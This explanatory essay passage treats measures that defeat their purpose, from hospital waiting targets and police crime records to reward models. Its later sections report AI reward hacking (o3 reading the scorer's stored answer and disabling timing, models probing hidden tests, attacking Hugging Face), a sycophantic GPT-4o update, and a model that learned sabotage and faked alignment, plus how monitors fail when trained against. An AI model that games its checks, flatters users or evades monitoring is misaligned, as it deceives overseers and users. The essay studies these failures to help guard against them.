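Pursuing an imperfect measure doesn't always make things worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso treated a reward model's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough, choosing higher scores keeps producing better answers. If very large errors are more common, the highest scores go mostly to ordinary answers that the reward model has greatly overrated, and the gain in quality disappears. In the open reward models the three tested, very large errors seemed to be rare enough. Gao and colleagues still saw quality decline, so the errors in their experiment were probably not independent of quality.

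Even in the bad case, that argument only brings quality back to where it started. A high score usually does real damage only when achieving it takes away from something else people value. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions for this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people value several things that compete for limited resources, and the measure leaves out at least one of them. Under fairly general assumptions, a system that keeps raising the measure will first use up any slack, then take resources from what the measure omits, and can make people much worse off than before. Boston's fixed repair budget has the same structure, because money spent on requests can't go to streets where nobody calls. But the city never pursued requests to the exclusion of everything else, which is one reason its failure was modest.

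Researchers later tried to make reward models harder to over-optimise. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and relied on the more pessimistic scores, which almost eliminated the decline with best-of-*n*. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models trained on the same data often shared mistakes, which a chatbot could still learn to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

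### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update with this kind of fault to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they said, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* on 2 May. In the second, it acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

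OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked helpful by itself. The company said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so it's uncertain how much the new reward contributed.

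Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests. It also seemed popular in an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version and others kept the old one. Some expert testers who spent time talking to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

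A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, which is much easier to judge than whether the reply was good for them. The A/B test might have caught the mistake if it had measured something different, but it also depended largely on what users liked in the short term, so its agreement with the ratings was less reassuring than it seemed. The expert testers were fewer and their complaint was vague, but they weren't judging the model only by whether it pleased them. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would be willing to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the numbers looked good.

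### More code, fewer extra releases

Companies that buy AI tools can make the same mistake about what they are getting. In research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

If a group of programmers used to produce 100 units of activity and 100 releases, they might now produce 280 units and 130 releases. Each release would involve more than twice as much activity as before. Since 180% is the top of the range, the usual gap is probably smaller. Some of the extra activity may have gone into improving each release, or into software that hadn't been released yet.

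A 30% increase in releases is still a large gain, so the overall result is not a ghost victory. Writing code is only one step in producing software. People also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and if those steps don't speed up, they limit how much faster software can be released. A manager who sees activity nearly triple and announces that the team is nearly three times as productive is claiming a ghost victory.

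Releases are a stand-in too, because a program that nobody uses does little good. That makes the download figures the more worrying part of the study, but they are also limited, because people have only so much time to try new software, and a program written for one small office may be valuable even if nobody else downloads it.

### The misalignment test

Heath's safeguard against the second kind is the "misalignment test", another part of his pre-gaming advice. A team imagines learning, some years from now, that its measure had been succeeding while its mission failed. It then asks what would have revealed this soonest, and which other measure it could switch to. Heath comes back to the underlying question in his later book *Reset*, in an extract published as *What's the Goal of the Goal?*

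For Boston, the earliest sign would probably have come from streets with no requests. Instead of inspecting all 1,600 miles every year, engineers could have scored a few hundred randomly chosen blocks and compared the ones residents had complained about with the rest. A developer training a chatbot can similarly pause at intervals and ask people to judge a fresh sample of its answers. If the reward model's score has risen since the last check and the human ratings haven't, the developer should end the training or retrain the reward model.

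The test only works if the second measure can come out badly when the first comes out well. OpenAI could have asked another million users whether they liked the new GPT-4o and still have missed the problem. It would have learned more by giving the model a few hundred bad business plans and counting how often it called them brilliant.

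## Third kind: hitting the number at the goal's expense

In Heath's main example of the third kind, which The Lean Thinker reprints, people met a target by harming those it was meant to help. Britain's Department of Health penalised hospitals when emergency patients waited more than four hours. Reported waits fell, but some hospitals had left patients in ambulances parked outside until staff thought they could see them within four hours of bringing them in. In Boston, by contrast, repairs went to the wrong streets because of residents' requests, without anyone having to cheat.

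### The four-hour target

The limit was part of a system of annual star ratings for English health organisations, which Bevan and Hood (2006) call "targets and terror" in *What's measured is what matters*. The recorded figures improved greatly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming in.

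Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Others moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds, which met a separate 12-hour limit on finding a bed for an admitted patient. The ambulance queues outside may also have hurt people who weren't in them, because a crew waiting to hand over one patient can't answer another call.

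In 2004/05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been dealt with in that time. Patients can misremember a wait, though they may also have counted time in an ambulance that the hospital left out.

The worst harm Bevan and Hood report came from a different target. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

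The collected studies found gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations. Nobody had systematically audited the figures, so it was unclear how much of the reported improvement was real.

### Fewer deaths

Hospitals can game a target and still treat patients better because of it. Testing this was difficult because England had introduced its four-hour limit on emergency department visits everywhere at once and had no systematic records of waits from before 2004. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, instead used records of 24.7 million emergency visits from April 2011 to March 2013, which showed a large spike of patients leaving just before the four-hour mark. They fitted a smooth curve to visits of under 180 minutes and over 400 minutes, then used it to estimate when everyone in between would have left without a deadline. The target had shortened visits in that range by 21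 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients it moved from after the four-hour mark to before it.

Patients with long waits tend to be sicker, so moving some of them across the line would raise the death rate just before four hours even if the target harmed nobody. The economists therefore calculated the death rate to expect from the new mix of patients:

expected rate = *ρ* × (rate for patients who would have left in time anyway) + (1 − *ρ*) × (rate for patients the target moved forward)

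Here *ρ* is the share who would have left in time anyway, and the two death rates again come from smooth curves. Suppose that share is 70%, with a death rate of 2.5%, and the other 30% have a death rate of 4%. The expected rate is then 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.95%. If 2.55% actually die, the target appears to have prevented 0.4 deaths per 100 patients.

Those inputs are invented, but the real effect was about that size. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. After a year the reduction was 3.1%. The version published in 2023 reports the same 21 minutes and 14%.

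Gruber and colleagues also found gaming. The target raised a patient's chance of being admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, but the researchers detected no significant increase in treatment on the ward. Hospitals seem to have admitted many of these patients to meet the time limit. The admissions also raised what the government paid hospitals, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%.

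Faster care, rather than the extra admissions, seems to have saved the lives. Waiting times and deaths fell more for patients with more dangerous conditions, but their admissions did not rise more. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but saved about as many lives.

The result depends on the hurried patients being similar to others who would have waited just as long. The two groups were about the same age and equally likely to have arrived by ambulance, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too cautious. A bigger limitation is that the hospital's clock started when patients entered the department, so the study could not count time in an ambulance outside, or anyone who died at home waiting for an ambulance stuck in the queue. The study also covers a later period than Bevan and Hood's evidence, and estimates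 only the deadline's effect beyond that of the staffing and computer systems hospitals had by then.

Even so, a 14% fall in deaths is hard to reconcile with the target being a ghost victory overall. Heath is right about the hospitals that kept patients outside, but there was real benefit alongside the gaming. Waiting is dangerous for very sick people, so much of what hospitals did to meet the target also helped patients. At the eye clinic, by contrast, the measure left out the people who had the most to lose.

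### Hiding crimes from CompStat

Heath worries about police misrecording crimes, which happened in New York in 2002. Police there were under pressure to show weekly falls in crime, so they recorded a series of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing and other misdemeanours. Nobody noticed the pattern for two months, until the police caught the attacker and he confessed.

Researchers usually see only the altered records. Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, found signs of alteration in reports that police had marked "unfounded", meaning they had decided no crime took place. Some reports really are unfounded, but their share should not jump just because a city adopts New York's CompStat meetings. Among large American cities between 1990 and 2013, the unfounded share of rape reports rose by 1.9 percentage points after adoption, an increase of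 about 28% relative to the average of 6.8%. Better record-keeping probably doesn't explain the rise, because it would likely have changed the figures for murder and car theft too, and they hardly moved.

Cities with CompStat also made at least 3,500 more arrests a year for minor offences, but recorded no fall in serious crime. If police were hiding crimes, recorded crime should have fallen even without a real improvement, so the lack of a fall is stronger evidence that there was no improvement. This result is an average across cities, however, so Moskos could still be right about New York in 1994.

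Eckhouse explains the arrests with a simple model in which even officers who care about the public end up doing less useful work. A supervisor who checks on an officer can't distinguish a stalled investigation from idleness, and penalises both. If *m* is the chance of a check, *z* the penalty and *p* the chance that an investigation succeeds, checks reduce the value of idling by *mz* and the value of investigating by (1 − *p*)*mz*. They don't affect minor arrests, which always produce a result. With made-up values of *z* = 5 and *p* = 0.3:

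| What the officer does | Value with no checks | Value with constant checks |
|---|---|---|
| Idles | 11 | 11 − 5 = 6 |
| Investigates a hard case | 10 | 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 |
| Makes minor arrests | 8 | 8 |

This officer idles when never checked and makes minor arrests when checked constantly. No level of checking in between makes the investigation the officer's best choice, although it may be what the supervisor wants most.

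### Reward hacking

The closest AI equivalent is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task. It is common in programming, where another program usually runs and scores a model's code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, METR asked o3 to make a calculation run faster. The code o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and disabled the step that allowed accurate timing.

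METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 did it every time. The research tasks were harder, and o3 could see the whole scoring program, which probably gave it more incentive to cheat and made cheating easier. METR also looked for reward hacking in different ways in the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

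The model could recognise what it was doing. After it planned the memory search, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions against cheating made little difference. In METR's results, reprinted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the increase to 95% amounts to three runs.

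Newer models still do it. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, collected several measurements from 2026:

| Who measured it | Model or setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February to March | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early set of long coding tasks | Tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts |
| Cursor, a maker of coding software, June | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a standard coding benchmark | 63% of its correct solutions were existing ones it had looked up |
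| Transluce, a research group, August | Real coding sessions with users | Nearly 2% contained severe cases of overstating success or evading monitoring |

These percentages have different denominators and don't form a trend. The first two come from tests, where cheating may be easier or more rewarding than in ordinary work. The Cursor result matters most to anyone reading a leaderboard. Of every 100 problems the model got right, it had worked out only about 37 itself, though it might have been able to solve some of the rest. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, but their methods of cheating have become more elaborate. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

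### When cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on coding tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to fool coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, chosen because those tricks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to deceive, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims, though they had not trained it to do any of these things. When they asked it to help with code for research on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

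Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but the habit mostly stopped spreading, possibly because the model was now following instructions rather than learning to defy them. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand the effect and that the method has gaps. The team had supplied the tricks and chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread but gives little evidence of how often it does in ordinary training.

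### How far the comparison with people goes

The hospital managers and o3 both met a measure while defeating its purpose, and both could have explained what the purpose was. A manager has to think of leaving patients outside and decide that keeping a good rating is worth it, but a model can learn to cheat without anyone, including the model, intending it. During training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and whatever scored well becomes more likely next time. If honest attempts mostly fail and one in a thousand happens to get a high score without doing the task, training will favour that one.

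A case from 2026 makes this easier to see. OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to give it a "nerdy" personality, but the reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Later models mentioned these creatures excessively. The same process produces cheating, but scheming is an unlikely explanation for this behaviour.

Incentives also affect people less reliably than they affect models. METR paid human programmers for high scores on the same kinds of tasks and knew of only one who had cheated as the models did, although a few had started their clocks late. The models received no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so their cheating was probably a habit from training. Campbell's law is about pressure on people, who can also feel shame, fear being caught or care about the work. A developer can't assume that a model has any of those restraints.

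### Heath's two tests for cheating

Heath proposes two tests to catch the third kind before a measure comes into use. One is the "lazy bureaucrat" test, which The Lean Thinker explains as looking for the easiest way to hit the number while changing as little as possible. For a four-hour limit, the easiest way is to start the clock later. For a coding task, it is often to change the scoring program, so a developer could ask people or another model to try that before training starts.

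The "defiling-the-mission" test means looking for ways that hitting the number now could do lasting damage. The name reflects Heath's view, in a passage Shen copied, that "gaming metrics" is too mild a phrase. A hospital manager who applied the test to the limit for new eye patients would have asked which other patients might lose their appointments.

Harm can also fall entirely outside the mission, which none of the three tests on The Lean Thinker's list covers. Heath gives an example in his interview with The Art of Manliness. New York City cut its tree-pruning budget, and the parks department saved money. Falling branches then injured people, and the city paid one man alone $11.5 million. Heath advises looking at the whole system, which in this case meant talking to the people who paid the city's legal claims.

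### Doubling output without more reversals

Heath also recommends pairing measures so that people can't improve one by neglecting the other. He took the idea from Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel. According to Shen's notes, paying cleaners by the square foot encourages them to clean badly, so Grove had a manager spot-check the quality. For data entry, he counted errors as well as documents.

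A large company recently provided a good test of pairing when it ordered its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 of them. Code changes per developer did double. The share of changes that developers later reversed, which is the obvious quality measure to pair with output, did not rise. The study estimates that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, changes per developer were 1.8 times as high and reversals 1.4 times as high. A developer who used to make 100 changes and reverse five would now make 180 and reverse seven, so the share would fall from 5% to about 3.9%.

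That is encouraging, and it makes the crudest kind of ghost victory unlikely, where developers add a lot of code that the company soon has to remove. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and the company had started to let AI review and approve some changes in place of people. The share of reversals could have stayed stable because the code was good or because checking became less careful. He and his colleagues also point out that counting reversals misses many defects and failures, and doesn't show how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

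Human attention to code has fallen in many other places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that publish AI-related code. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Cleaner or more repetitive code might need fewer comments, but a company in this position should add a third measure that doesn't depend on anyone happening to notice a problem. It could have experienced engineers examine a random sample of accepted changes in detail, then ask the developers responsible to explain how the changes work.

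### Keeping a check out of training

A developer training a model can pair the model's score with a check that isn't used in training, such as a set of hidden tests. If the model passes 95% of its training tests but only 60% of the hidden ones, much of its apparent skill is probably specific to the training tests. Another such check is a monitor, usually a second model, that reads the first model's reasoning and looks for cheating.

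Hidden tests work only if the model being tested can't see them. Rogero reports that METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR did not consider the model's results on its software tasks a robust measure of its abilities.

A monitor has a different weakness, because developers have an obvious reason to train against it. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs, crudely in 80 and subtly in 20, and the monitor catches 90% of the crude cases and 10% of the subtle ones. It flags 74 runs. The developer penalises flagged runs until the crude cheating disappears, but subtle cheating rises to 40 runs, of which the monitor flags four. Detected cheating has fallen by about 95%, but actual cheating has fallen by only 60%, and the monitor now misses 90% of cases, up from 26%.

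These numbers are made up, but METR cites OpenAI research in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes found ways to cheat that were harder to detect. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and fixing them, without punishing the model for being caught. This is slower because someone has to understand each trick, and it doesn't help with tricks the monitor misses.
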